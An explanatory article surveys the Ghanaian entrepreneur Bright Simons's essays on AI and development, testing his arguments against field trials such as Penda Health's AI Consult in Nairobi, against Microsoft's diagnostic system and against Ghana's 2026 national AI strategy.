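# Bright Simons on the promise and risks of artificial intelligence for Africa

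## Who is Bright Simons, and what has he written about AI?

Bright Simons is a Ghanaian technology entrepreneur and policy analyst. He founded mPedigree, a company that lets shoppers check by phone whether a medicine is genuine, and is honorary vice-president of the IMANI Centre for Policy and Education, a Ghanaian think tank. He has written about artificial intelligence (AI) since 2016, chiefly in four texts. They range from an optimistic essay about jobs to a warning that AI may erode the human exchange it learns from. Two of the four deal with Africa or with poor countries generally, and the other two with AI in general.

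### Career and affiliations

mPedigree began with counterfeit medicines, and its method starts at the factory. Simons described it in an interview with Oxford's Global Economic Governance Programme, *Bright Simons, mPedigree*. The company supplies manufacturers with tags that give each pack an identity of its own, such as radio-frequency chips or labels with serial numbers. It buys some of these from partners in China and passes them to drug companies in India, China and elsewhere, which put them on the packaging before the goods leave for Africa. The buyer then sends a free text message and learns at once whether the medicine is a counterfeit, according to the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, in *Bright Simons on Sounds Robotic* (2019), its page for a podcast with him. The checks also produce data about the supply chain, which the manufacturers value.

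mPedigree has worked with Sanofi, Roche and Novartis on medicines and with Bayer and Syngenta on farm products. It built AgroTrack with COMESA, a bloc of 21 African states. Seed regulators in Kenya and Malawi use the platform to issue quality certificates that farmers can verify on their phones. The Africa Policy Research Institute's short biography, *Bright Simons*, credits mPedigree with securing billions of products and protecting tens of millions of consumers, but gives no source for either figure.

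This background explains much of how he writes about AI. His business uses text messages, which are simple technology, but it also has to get a European drug company, an Indian factory and an African regulator to work to the same rules, which is harder. Simons told his Oxford interviewers that he had to mediate between firms that interpreted the same international standards differently. When he later ranked the sources of power in the digital economy, he put the links between organisations above both data and algorithms. That view may be right, but it also suits his commercial interests, because he owns a firm that sells such links.

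Simons does policy work alongside the company. He was IMANI's vice-president from 2006 to 2013 and has held the honorary title since, according to *Bright Simons*, his World Economic Forum author page. Salzburg Global's *Bright A. Simons* adds that he led the think tank's research for more than a decade. Much of his commentary uses figures to criticize public projects. In the Oxford interview, he put the lifetime cost of Ghana's national identity card at 1.2 billion dollars and pointed out that the private contractor was holding back 3.5 million cards over a debt it claimed from the state. In *Bright Simons emerges as leading voice for evidence-based policy, civic accountability in Africa*, a news agency profile from December 2025, Akorlie mentions that Simons uses the word "katanomics" for the gap between political rhetoric and sound policy in many African countries. Simons admits to a bias,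 saying at Oxford that as an activist, "I'm often more inclined to focus on what is not going right."

Since late 2024 he has also been a senior visiting fellow at ODI Global, a development think tank in London. Earlier he held fellowships at Harvard and a research scholarship in astrophysics at Durham. His published biographies list no post in AI research, so his essays are best read as those of a well-informed user and critic of technology.

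Simons formerly sat on Microsoft's first advisory council for Africa. Salzburg Global's biography of him, updated in November 2025, lists the seat as a past role but gives no years. Microsoft sells AI services and has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. There is little sign that the connection softened his views. In his published work, he is sceptical about what ChatGPT can do for poor countries, and he counts Microsoft among the large platforms that he expects to keep their hold on some markets. The author's note under his 2026 essay mentions mPedigree, IMANI and ODI Global but not Microsoft.

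### The texts on AI

- November 2016, World Economic Forum. In *Artificial intelligence will save jobs, not destroy them. Here's how*, Simons asks whether AI will soon make large numbers of workers redundant or will help mid-level workers to do more.
- December 2019, Center for Global Development. In *A Farewell to Disruption in a Post-Platform World*, he asks who holds power in the digital economy: the owners of data, the owners of algorithms, or those who connect the two.
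- Early 2023, place of first publication unclear. In *Will ChatGPT Transform International Development?*, he asks whether systems like ChatGPT can make up for the experts whom poor countries lack.
- April 2026, The Ideas Letter. In *The Social Edge of Intelligence*, he asks what becomes of AI if people, by relying on it, stop producing the rich exchange of language on which it was trained.

The 2023 essay is the only one without a firm date. The Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline carries an undated copy. Simons must have finished the essay between January and March 2023, because he discusses ChatGPT's performance on a Wharton business school MBA test, which made news that January, and treats GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March, as a model still to come. The blog post *Thought Experiments* (2026) reproduces the opening of the 2026 essay and gives its date as 16 April.

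The 2023 essay is about development, with Liberia as its main case. The 2019 paper describes the digital economy as a whole, and AI is only one of the forces considered in it, but Simons wrote it partly to caution start-ups in poor countries. The 2016 essay does not discuss Africa and takes its evidence from American job vacancies, British supermarket checkouts and Australian mines. The 2026 essay mentions Africa only once, in a thought experiment involving Egypt in 3000 BC. Simons may well believe that the arguments of the 2016 and 2026 essays hold for Accra or Monrovia, but he does not make that case in either, so applying them there is the reader's inference.

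The record beyond these four texts is thin, consisting mostly of essays and a few interviews. The journalist Faustine Ngila conducted the most useful interview for the Kenyan newspaper group Nation soon after the 2019 paper. In it, Simons restated his theory in plainer words and spoke about AI and African start-ups. The announced subject of the May 2019 podcast was the problems of innovation in poor countries, with AI mentioned only in the series title. Simons has a large following on social media, but his settled positions on AI are in the essays, where he mostly interprets other people's research. The closest he comes to testing an AI system himself is a conversation with ChatGPT about finance in the developing world, which he annotated for the 2023 essay.

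### Leapfrogging

Many hopes for AI in Africa rest on the older idea of leapfrogging, in which a poor country skips stages of development by adopting new technology, as when a country with few landlines goes straight to mobile phones. Simons (2019), in *Why "Leapfrogging" in Frontier Markets Isn't Working*, argued that this happens far less than its admirers think. The note barely discusses AI, but his later doubts about AI follow similar reasoning.

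Simons begins with his trouble getting an Uber in Accra in late 2018. Drivers accepted his request and then circled, or rang to say they were far away. It took him a week to find one of the causes. He had set his account to pay by card, but the drivers wanted cash so they could informally borrow Uber's share and pay it over when it suited them. Simons argues that in the United States and Europe, Uber relies on partners to remove such problems. Carmakers help it influence the quality of the cars, and payment companies let it pay drivers quickly. Uber used the same app in Ghana but lacked those partners. Most of the drivers he studied in African countries were also hired drivers, who had less reason than owner-drivers to care whether the service worked.

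He concludes from this that, in general, the digital part of a new product spreads easily, but the cooperation that makes it useful has to grow locally, through firms that experiment together and share risks. He calls this co-innovation. Where co-innovation is weak, a start-up has to build everything itself. The Nigerian online retailer Konga set up its own payment system, courier network, warehouses and call centres while it was still working out its business, and its owners sold it cheaply after investors had put in nearly 80 million dollars.

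Simons also questioned the success story that writers on innovation told about Nollywood, Nigeria's film industry, which they said had created a million jobs and 3.3 billion dollars of output. He could find no study behind the figures. By his count, the industry's 30 registered guilds had about 7,000 members in total. The national film regulator listed fewer than ten new titles a week, against the fifty that people usually quote. Guild membership is a poor measure of employment in an informal industry, as his own comparison with Hollywood shows. He cites some 200,000 union members there and 2.1 million jobs, and the same ratio would give Nollywood roughly 70,000 jobs, still far short of a million.

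The note's evidence mixes personal observation with selected companies, so it supports a diagnosis better than a general law. Simons concedes that start-ups fail everywhere and that insurers working through mobile phone companies have made headway in several countries. His own firm is also an awkward case for his theory. In the Oxford interview he claimed that Nigeria's system for tracking medicines from factory to patient surpasses what the United States or Britain has achieved, which sounds very much like leapfrogging. His explanation at least fits the theory, since he credits easier coordination and a willingness to experiment.

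### From expert systems to language models

The hope that thinking machines could make up for missing specialists is also older than ChatGPT. In the 2023 essay, Simons begins the history of this hope with Herbert Simon, the American political scientist who later won the Nobel Prize in economics. In January 1956 Herbert Simon told a class at what is now Carnegie Mellon University that he had helped to invent a thinking machine. Bright Simons traces expert systems back to Herbert Simon's circle, though the connection is indirect. Historians usually credit the first expert systems to Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Herbert Simon's, whose group at Stanford began work on a program for identifying molecules in 1965.

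An expert system is a program that applies rules taken from human experts. A specialist called a knowledge engineer interviews an expert, such as an experienced doctor, and writes down how the doctor decides. One rule might be to consider a certain disease if the patient has particular symptoms and a particular history, and another might be to avoid a treatment if the patient takes a certain drug. A health worker enters the facts of a case, and the program applies the rules to produce a recommendation. Because people wrote the rules, they can inspect them to see why the program reached its answer.

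Japan committed the most to this approach. In 1982 its industry ministry, MITI, launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to lead the world in AI with computers that would process knowledge as well as data. Simons calls it a spectacular failure. A successor programme aimed at computers that people could address through speech, facial expressions and gestures, but it also faded away. He sees two ambitions in these projects, expert problem-solving and easy conversation, and says some people think ChatGPT has nearly achieved both.

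Aid agencies took an interest in expert systems during the 1990s. Simons cites a 1992 review of their use in health that Dayo Forster wrote for a Canadian agency. The systems appealed at the time as a way to get the most out of very scarce resources. Health was an obvious candidate because it depends so much on precise knowledge, such as the right interval between vaccine doses or whether a drug is safe for a particular woman. But a 1996 survey of published systems by the American academic Sean Eom found that business dominated the field. Most of the programs handled repetitive procedures, and only a few helped with the open-ended questions that development work tends to raise.

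Liberia's shortage of doctors shows why the idea remains appealing. Simons says the country has 300 doctors for 5.3 million people, or about one for every 17,700. They include eleven paediatricians, six ophthalmologists and two psychiatrists, but no urologists. He asks the reader to imagine an AI that made each specialist ten times as productive. He doesn't mention that this would not help with urology, where there are no specialists to assist. AI would have to replace the urologist or enable a general doctor to do the urologist's work, which is much harder than helping someone who already knows the field.

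The first wave of optimism faded, and Simons says little about why. He cites no clinic in a poor country where an expert system succeeded or failed, so he describes what people hoped for more than how the systems performed. Computer scientists usually explain that interviewing experts was slow and the rules needed constant upkeep. Experts also could not state much of what they knew.

Developers don't need the interviews to build a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. They train it on very large amounts of text. The model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a passage, and the training process adjusts its internal numbers whenever the prediction is off. Nobody writes down rules about medicine or law, so the model's abilities in those fields come from patterns in the text. Simons stresses how far this departs from the older vision. The builders of expert systems had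 expected progress to come from ever more refined rules, but it came from enormous increases in data. The switch made it cheap to offer one system for almost any question, and by early 2023 the prospect of LLM-powered assistants in the social services of Gambia, Liberia or Laos looked exciting again, though Simons immediately questions that excitement in the essay.

Much of his doubt concerns tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by doing a job and rarely write down. A nurse who has worked for years in one district knows which patients will not come back for a second appointment and which supplier's deliveries run late. In the 2026 essay, Simons writes that people acquire such knowledge by absorbing an institution's norms, practising under supervision and making mistakes while the stakes are still manageable. An expert system lacked whatever the expert could not tell the knowledge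 engineer in an interview. An LLM is trained on far more text than any knowledge engineer could collect, but that text also lacks what the nurse never wrote down.

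## Can ChatGPT and similar systems make up for Africa's shortage of experts?

In early 2023 many people working in development saw ChatGPT as what Simons called a "multipurpose social development consultancy in a box". He quotes the consulting firm McKinsey, which had reviewed about 160 uses of AI for social purposes and thought they could help hundreds of millions of people. He uses Liberia as his own example but leaves readers to do the arithmetic.

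Simons imagines AI making Liberia's specialists ten times as productive. If it did the same for all 300 of the country's doctors, Liberia would have the equivalent of 3,000, or one for every 1,770 people instead of every 17,700. It would still be short of doctors, with just under 0.6 per 1,000 people. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, give about 0.3 for sub-Saharan Africa and 3.9 for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, so Liberia would have almost double the regional average but about a seventh of the OECD's. Simons's count of no urologists in Liberia may be out of date, since an undated post by the medical charity IVUmed, *Making lasting change in Liberia*, describes work alongside "Liberia's urologists".

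Simons cites no system that has raised anyone's output tenfold, and most of the essay explains why he doesn't expect one soon.

### Why Simons doubts it

Simons says that a language model gives the safe, most likely answer, whereas the best experts are valuable because they see when the right answer is an unusual one. Developers could make a model favour unusual answers, but he considers that too risky while they are trying to keep bias out. His point is fair for top consultants, but it may matter less in a rural clinic, where most patients have common illnesses and reliable, ordinary answers could be better than what they get now.

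He also asks who will write the prompts. A complex job has many parts, so someone has to order the questions sensibly, notice weak answers, ask again and combine the results. Simons points to the Wharton exam, where hints from a human expert considerably improved ChatGPT's answers. Giving such hints takes broad competence in the subject. A health ministry might therefore save money on specialists only to spend it on capable generalists, who are also scarce in poor countries.

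Simons is not impressed by ChatGPT's success in medical licensing exams, because a model that has absorbed enough text can cover an exam's syllabus and marking scheme. Work in a Liberian field hospital follows no syllabus. Much of what staff need to know there is in private databases or in people's heads, and conditions keep changing. Simons accepts that we use the same exams to select human doctors, but says we do so because we assume that a person who passes can adapt to the people and circumstances around them, which we have no grounds to assume about a model.

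His most speculative reason concerns discovery. Many breakthroughs are counterintuitive, he writes, and some offend the sensibilities of their time. Developers want a chatbot to sound like a reasonable person of today, and the better they succeed, the less likely it is to produce an idea that such a person would reject. In support, he says that Soviet and Chinese Marxists dismissed AI as reactionary science well into the 1970s. The date looks wrong for the Soviet Union, since the Communist Party's 1961 programme endorsed cybernetics, the field that then included such work. The example is also about people rejecting an unsettling idea, and Simons gives none of a model missing a sound finding because its makers had made it too agreeable.

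Simons expected GPT-4 and its successors to be more accurate and efficient, but he argues that this would not solve these problems, because the problems come from the philosophy behind such tools. He says that only the governance of the technology can solve them, but he doesn't explain what that governance would involve.

### A conversation about crypto

As an example, Simons asked ChatGPT about decentralised finance (financial services that run on blockchains without a bank in the middle) and whether it could bring more people in poor countries into the financial system. ChatGPT did well on exam-style questions. When asked about regulation, it offered platitudes about regulators and industry working together and missed much of what his questions implied. Simons attributes this to a lack of open material on West Africa's debates about crypto rules. He compares these answers to coffee-break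 conversation, which might pass on a conference stage but is useless to someone who has to make a decision. He got better answers by rewording his prompts, but only as he came to understand the model's weaknesses.

The trial's vindication of Simons's argument is not self-evident, as he says it is. Simons, who was sceptical, questioned one early model on a subject he chose himself, and nobody else scored the answers. He also didn't compare ChatGPT with any alternative. For a finance ministry, the realistic alternative may be a junior consultant who offers much the same platitudes.

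*Quality and Accountability of Large Language Models (LLMs) in Healthcare* (2024) describes a more systematic test of early ChatGPT, using 27 trials with simulated patients and covering nine diseases that are common in poorer countries. ChatGPT made the correct diagnosis in 74.1% of the trials, though its performance varied between trials of the same disease. This study was also small, but it shows how often the model was wrong.

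### AI Consult in Nairobi

The best evidence from African health care comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns. In 2019 and 2020 Penda built decision trees into its electronic records, close to an old expert system, to remind staff how to handle some common conditions. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report that adherence to guidelines rose within a year from a national baseline of 40% to over 90%, with help from other quality work at the same time. Ordinary, likely answers evidently helped a lot there. But the decision trees were narrow and did not work well for the variety of cases an officer sees in a day.

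Penda's next tool, AI Consult, uses an OpenAI language model. Officers had to click a button to use the first version, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. The second version runs in the background. When the officer finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis, the software sends the record so far to the model with a prompt that summarises the relevant guidelines. The model returns a colour. Green means no concern, and yellow means there is advice that the officer can choose to open. Red brings up a warning that the officer has to acknowledge before going on, though the officer still makes the decision.

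In early 2025 Penda gave the second version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits, and doctors who did not know which clinicians had the tool reviewed a sample of 5,666. In the main study period they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or roughly one avoided in every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with AI Consult. Among patients who answered a follow-up call eight days after their visit, 3.8% in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the reviewing doctors. When two doctors rated the same visit, they often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

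Much of the detail supports Simons's point about local knowledge. Early versions of the tool called for tests that Penda's clinics could not do. The team first considered having the model check the record when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Penda learned this by testing the tool in its own clinics, and a model probably could not have learned it from text. Installing the software did little by itself. Treatment errors fell by only about 4% in the first month, which may have been chance. The larger gains came after Penda began coaching its clinicians and showing them how they compared with their colleagues.

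The Nairobi experience weakens his case on prompting, though, because the officers did not have to write any prompts. A small team wrote them for everyone, and Penda could spread the cost over about 400,000 visits a year.

Agweyu's team then ran a stricter test at 16 Penda clinics. Between April and July 2025 it randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Within 14 days, 2.2% of patients had a treatment failure with AI and 2.0% without. After the team adjusted for differences between officers and between clinics, the estimate favoured the tool, but the plausible range was from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. So the trial did not show that patients did better with AI, and it makes a large benefit unlikely. Reviewers did judge the officers' diagnoses, treatment plans and notes to be better with AI.

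Bad advice does not seem to be the explanation. Experts examined 1,000 of the red warnings and rated about 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice in full only 19.5% of the time, and the experts thought 72% of their decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. This time nobody introduced extra incentives to use the tool. Penda was already a well-run private network with few treatment failures, which left little room for improvement. A rural public clinic might have more mistakes to catch, but it might also have fewer of the drugs and tests needed to act on a correct warning.

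Consultation length is the most relevant result for the Liberian arithmetic, and the median was 11 minutes with or without AI Consult. The tool improved parts of the visit but did not let officers see more patients, let alone ten times as many. The model cost four US cents per patient, so price was not the obstacle. A likelier way to stretch 300 doctors is to have people with shorter training handle most primary care, as Kenya already does. Software that checks their work could make this safer, although the trial has not yet shown that it makes patients healthier.

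### Pupils in Nigeria and business owners in Kenya

The evidence from teaching is more encouraging. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, evaluated an after-school English programme at nine public secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria. Over six weeks in 2024, pupils aged about 15 could attend twelve 90-minute sessions, working in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that then ran on GPT-4. Applicants who won a place by lottery scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than those who did not. A gain of that size would move an average pupil from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. The lottery winners also did better in the regular end-of-year English exam, which covered far more than the programme had.

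Teachers had three days of training for this. They opened each session with a prepared prompt, which told the chatbot to act as a tutor and not simply hand over answers, and walked around the room keeping pupils on task. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of a chatbot, a supervising teacher and up to 18 hours of extra practice, and its results don't show how much the chatbot contributed. De Simone and colleagues also cite a study in Ghana in which pupils used an AI maths tutor on a phone for an hour a week, on their own, and gained 0.36 standard deviations. Teachers may be less essential than the Nigerian trial's design suggests, at least for practising maths.

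All groups of pupils in Benin City benefited, but those who were already doing well gained more. The gap was much worse in business advice. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports an experiment with 640 small business owners in Kenya. Its researchers also describe the experiment, less formally, in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. They gave half the owners a WhatsApp contact linked to GPT-4, which was instructed to act as a Kenyan business adviser, and the other half an online training guide. They found no clear average effect on revenue or profit from May to November 2023. But among owners whose businesses had been doing poorly at the start, those with the AI adviser ended up nearly 10% worse off than those without it. Among the stronger half, the adviser may have raised results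 by about 15%.

The weaker owners asked questions as good as the stronger owners' and received similar advice, but they used it differently. GPT-4 gave everyone both generic suggestions and ideas that fitted their particular business. Weaker owners tended to pick the generic ones, such as cutting prices or advertising more, which reduced their margins or raised their costs. Stronger owners were choosier. One car-wash owner began selling cold drinks to waiting customers, and a cybercafe owner started renting out gaming accessories.

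Simons was right that a model's commonplace answers can be of little use, and here they seem to have done harm. But the model also produced better ideas. In his account of prompting, the scarce skill is asking good questions, but in Kenya it was judging the answers. This weakens the hope that AI can replace missing expertise, because the people with the least expertise are the worst placed to tell good advice from bad. AI Consult avoided some of this problem by giving narrow warnings about a specific patient to someone with medical training. Nobody has shown that the same approach can work for a question as open as how to run a shop.

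### Harder cases and later models

All these field studies used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are now old models. The best source for a test of newer ones is Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), which accompanied a paper in the journal *Science*. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, coordinates several AI agents that work like a panel of doctors. They question a simulated patient, order tests, debate the possibilities and settle on a diagnosis. The Korean report *Better Than a Doctor* (Park, 2026) gives the results for 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system diagnosed 83% of them correctly, compared with 22% for general physicians working unaided and 36% for those using textbooks and internet searches. On a separate set of emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

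This seriously weakens two of Simons's objections. The obvious answer tends to be wrong in hard cases like these, so a system that could only make safe bets should have done poorly. MAI-DxO also chooses for itself what to ask next and how to combine the answers, work that Simons thought required an expensive generalist. The exam objection is weaker too, because the system had to find the relevant facts one at a time, as a doctor does, instead of reading them in a neat exam question.

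His claim about later models has the same weaknesses. Syzov (2026), in the Ukrainian report *Microsoft Says Its AI Outperforms Doctors in Complex Cases*, writes that Microsoft tried MAI-DxO with models from several companies and that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models. Syzov also notes that hospitals usually give such cases to specialists or teams, whom Microsoft left out of the comparison. This caveat matters less in Liberia, where a specialist is often unavailable, than in Boston.

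Simons's objection about the field hospital is about as strong as it was in 2023. Microsoft's system was tested in a simulation, where patients answer every question and laboratories never run out of reagents. The system may recognise a rare kidney disease from a scan, but a clinic without a scanner can't supply the image, and a correct diagnosis doesn't provide a surgeon. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation also did not establish what happens to patients. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, but it will show little about clinics that lack staff and supplies. The Penda trial also supports Simons's position, since good advice there did not clearly lead to better health.

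Simons has changed his account of where a model's ability comes from. In 2023 he attributed the leap in performance to huge increases in data. In his 2026 essay for The Ideas Letter he credits the social complexity of the civilisation that produced the text, and rejects explanations based on a model's design, size, computing power or even training data. The Microsoft results cast some doubt on the newer view, because the models compared had all learned from much the same civilisation's writing, yet some were far better at diagnosis than others.

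## Who gains when African economies depend on foreign AI and data?

A clinic in Nairobi can rent a very good model for a few cents per patient, but cheap access does not determine who gets the profits and the bargaining power. In a 2019 paper for the Center for Global Development, three years before ChatGPT, Simons argued that the biggest winners in the digital economy would be the firms that connect other people's data to other people's algorithms. The paper covers the whole world, and most of its implications for Africa are discouraging.

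### Data, algorithms and integrations

Simons expected that for "the coming decade, at least", power would go to whoever could link the most varied data to the most varied algorithms, even if competitors owned both. He was arguing against two popular views. One is that data is the new oil, so the companies that collect the most will dominate every industry. The other is that the owners of the best algorithms, usually meaning AI, will dominate. He thought each view described a period that was already passing. Around 2000, companies rose on clever algorithms, such as Google's for indexing the web. Platforms then grew strong on the data of everyone who connected to them.

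He calls such a link an integration. The term covers any link through which separate parties must keep agreeing with each other to deliver a service, not just software that lets two computers exchange data. For example, a hospital and an insurer have an integration if they must keep agreeing on which treatments the insurer will pay for.

In many integrations, a large platform writes a single set of terms and thousands of small firms accept it, so each extra link costs the platform very little. Simons calls these integrations monocentric. A polycentric integration joins different kinds of organisations, none of which can dictate to the others. They may have different laws, record-keeping and goals. In container shipping, for example, freight forwarders, customs officers, health inspectors, hauliers and insurers all have to cooperate before a container reaches its owner.

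Hyper-integration is his name for the trend towards needing more of these links, and more varied ones, to supply even a basic product. He sees four forces behind it:

- Risk: platforms find it harder to leave others to deal with the harm they cause. Facebook had nearly 30,000 people policing its platform, and Airbnb had to connect to city governments' systems to satisfy zoning rules.
- Fraud: some Uber drivers installed apps that faked their location to inflate distances, and Uber needed information from other companies to catch them.
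- Performance: no company does everything well, so many hand a job such as billing to a specialist.
- Coverage: once technology companies have filled the easy markets, they look for growth in health, education and farming, where much of the work happens offline. Simons explains Google's partnership with the Royal Free Hospital in London this way.

A company in the right place in this web gains what Simons calls lattice power. It can charge others because they have to go through it, whether or not its product is any good. He points to US airlines that cut lounge access for some of their most loyal passengers and gave it to holders of certain credit cards, because the airlines' link with the card companies had become worth more than those passengers' goodwill. He thinks lattice power is harder to break than ordinary market power, because newcomers can't tell which part of the web to attack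 and regulators find it much harder to deal with than a single dominant platform.

Events since 2019 don't fit this ranking well. OpenAI became powerful through an algorithm trained on a vast amount of text, and it needed few partners to reach the public. But it did need one very large partner, Microsoft, for computing power, which Simons leaves out of his list of what confers power.

### What each new link costs a start-up

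Hopes for African start-ups often rest on a pattern described by the American business scholar Clayton Christensen. A successful company keeps adding features until its product is expensive and cumbersome. A newcomer sells a simpler version to people the company ignores, improves it, and eventually takes the company's customers too. Japanese carmakers did roughly this to American and European ones in the 1960s and 1970s. People who talk about leapfrogging have a similar hope for whole countries.

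Simons argues that this route is closing. A newcomer can simplify a product but not the links to banks, regulators and phone companies that make it work. Each link takes engineers, lawyers and time, so a start-up busy fitting in with partners has less energy for anything new. He also thinks each link now brings in less than it used to.

His starkest example compares Google with Cellulant, an African payments company. In 2002 Google linked its advertising system to AOL, then a giant among American internet providers. Four Google engineers managed the link, and Simons estimates that it created about 2 billion dollars in company value over its useful life. Cellulant needed as many as 250 integrations to reach a value of 100 million dollars, or about 400,000 dollars per integration. By these figures, the AOL link was worth about 5,000 times as much as each Cellulant integration.

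Simons's comparison of Google and Cellulant doesn't show that links have lost value over time. He set one of Google's best deals against the average of all Cellulant's links, and Google presumably had other links in 2002 that earned very little. The companies also differ in many other ways. AOL brought Google millions of fairly rich users at once, whereas Cellulant had to connect to banks and phone companies country by country. Rich and poor markets would produce a gap like this even if nothing had changed since 2002. Simons says the burden has nothing to do with Africa's particular conditions, but these two cases don't rule out those conditions as a cause.

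He tracked start-up programmes such as Y Combinator for five years and reports that new ventures needed far more polycentric links to reach the same valuation. In a preliminary study, he also found that start-ups whose links multiplied faster gained value faster. But successful companies attract partners, so the rise in value may have caused the growth in links. The correlation also doesn't show whether each link is worth less than before. A proper test would follow many similar companies for years and record what each link cost and earned.

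MicroEnsure, which arranges insurance for poor households, better illustrates the burden, though not the trend. It relied on more than 200 integrations. In Rwanda it joined government agencies and farm businesses in a scheme that collapsed in late 2014. Simons blames weak links, which left MicroEnsure to bear most of the burden of maintaining trust.

### Shared platforms

Simons proposes sharing that cost through what he calls a honeycomb, in which governments, businesses and civic groups together build standard, reusable integrations and offer them cheaply to start-ups. The government contributes legal authority, businesses contribute operational capacity, and civic groups hold both to account. Consumers give the system legitimacy by using it. A start-up could then use integrations that already connect to the hospitals or banks it needs.

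Simons used Ghana's payment system as his example of what happens without one. By 2019 the country had policies and national switches, the central systems that route payments between institutions. Yet for years the banks had refused to allow full direct debits across rival banks and payment services, which left many start-ups' products in limbo. Simons thought the banks' fears were valid, because fraud had hobbled some payment platforms and some banks had exploited loopholes in how accounts were settled. He concluded that Ghana lacked links to institutions that could absorb these risks, such as those that provide identity checks, escrow, arbitration, credit records and state guarantees.

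The honeycomb is the most useful idea in the paper and probably the hardest to carry out. Simons wants honeycombs partly because institutions in poor countries are weak, but a honeycomb needs a fairly capable state. He proposes writing the rules into the technology so that they depend less on officials. Software can enforce a payment deadline, but it can't make a ministry share its records or a court hear a case promptly. Whoever runs the honeycomb would also hold a great deal of lattice power, and Simons says little about how to prevent its abuse beyond giving civic groups a monitoring role.

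### The price of private data

In the 2023 essay, Simons applied this reasoning to language models. He argued that AI companies would have to compete for access to private data to fill gaps in their models' coverage of places like Accra. That would raise their costs, and the poor would be the first to lose access to AI. He took the lawsuits over AI image generation as an early sign of this and compared the politics of data to the politics of natural resources. He also thought large organisations would learn to build AI around their own knowledge, and general suppliers such as OpenAI would lose their advantage. He expected a "balkanised" market in which the real business would be adapting AI to each company.

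Penda's low costs suggest that the forecast about prices has been wrong so far. Penda also avoided the obstacle Simons described by renting OpenAI's algorithm to use with its own private data, so OpenAI did not have to buy the clinics' records. Simons was more accurate about adapting AI to each organisation, which is what Penda's team spent its time on. Poorer users may still lose out, though for a different reason from the one he gave. Clinics with paper records and no engineers have no digital system to connect to the AI.

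Africans also supply AI companies with labour. Simons mentions this in one sentence, noting that critics had condemned ChatGPT "for using sweatshops in Africa". He was probably thinking of the Kenyan workers who labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI's filters, many for less than two dollars an hour. He doesn't discuss their pay or what might improve it, but his theory suggests that they gained so little because a buyer that can easily move the work to another country can set the terms.

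### Ghana's bid for sovereignty

Ghana's government, by contrast, has concluded from its dependence on foreign technology that it should own more of the technology itself. President John Dramani Mahama launched a national AI strategy in April 2026. According to the communication ministry (2026), he said the country would not remain a passive consumer. Much of the plan is based on data sovereignty, the idea that a country should control the data its people and institutions produce.

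The *Republic of Ghana National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that officials who use foreign AI systems send confidential government information to other countries. It adds that models trained on foreign data make more mistakes in Ghana and can discriminate against people whom the data leaves out. *Preparing Ghana for the Artificial Intelligence Ghanaians Want* argues that companies from rich countries often test their technology on Africans and gather their data under the guise of philanthropy. Once a company has copied the data, Ghana has less bargaining power because it can't take the data back or sell it to that company again.

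The strategy therefore proposes GhanaChat, a language model that would be trained on the government's own data and that every agency would have to use. The strategy also aims for Ghana to have a trillion tokens (fragments of words) of local data by 2030, with 80% of it open only to people who prove their identity with a Ghanaian ID card. The ministry also wants Ghana to have a private lab with more than 10 billion cedis in funding that competes worldwide, as China's DeepSeek does.

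Under Simons's 2019 theory, owning the data or a local model is not enough. GhanaChat could know every tax rule and still be unable to settle a taxpayer's query unless the revenue authority let it see the taxpayer's file and agreed to stand by its answer. The ministry recognises this. It complains that Ghana's data sits in silos, and it plans a data exchange hub and national agreements on sharing. These plans look much like the shared platforms Simons wanted, and they would probably help start-ups more than the 80% rule. That rule would shut out honest foreign partners who might make the data more valuable, but it would not stop someone with a valid card from passing the data on to anyone.

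Ghana's data protection chief, Arnold Kavaarpuo, seems to see power much as Simons does. At a summit in Accra in September 2026, covered in AIthropology Lab's *Accra, nea efi dan no mu ba abɔnten* (2026), he said power runs through cloud services, digital identity, payments, AI models and access to markets. He thought no single African regulator could control it.

The plans for computing power are harder to take seriously. The strategy calls for 10²¹ operations per second by 2027, counting private facilities, and 10²⁵ by 2035. The first target is roughly what a million of Nvidia's H100 chips can do. *Ghana to invest $250m in AI Centre, launch national strategy* (Nutsugah, 2026) reports that the government has announced 250 million dollars for a computing centre. Even if all of it went on chips, at about 30,000 dollars each, it would buy fewer than 10,000. The ministry also wants the country's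 energy capacity to grow between threefold and tenfold every year. Even the lower rate would multiply capacity by more than 6,000 over eight years.

Simons doesn't appear to have published a view of the whole strategy, but he challenged the minister over the computing centre at a forum in October 2026. According to *Bright Simons questions feasibility of Ghana's AI compute centre* (2026), he said such centres need electricity at 3 to 5 cents, presumably per kilowatt-hour, and that at 10 to 12 cents Ghana's would have to charge more or depend on subsidies. He also doubted that the country could supply enough water or steady power. He asked what had changed since earlier efforts to get the government to use local email and payroll software failed.

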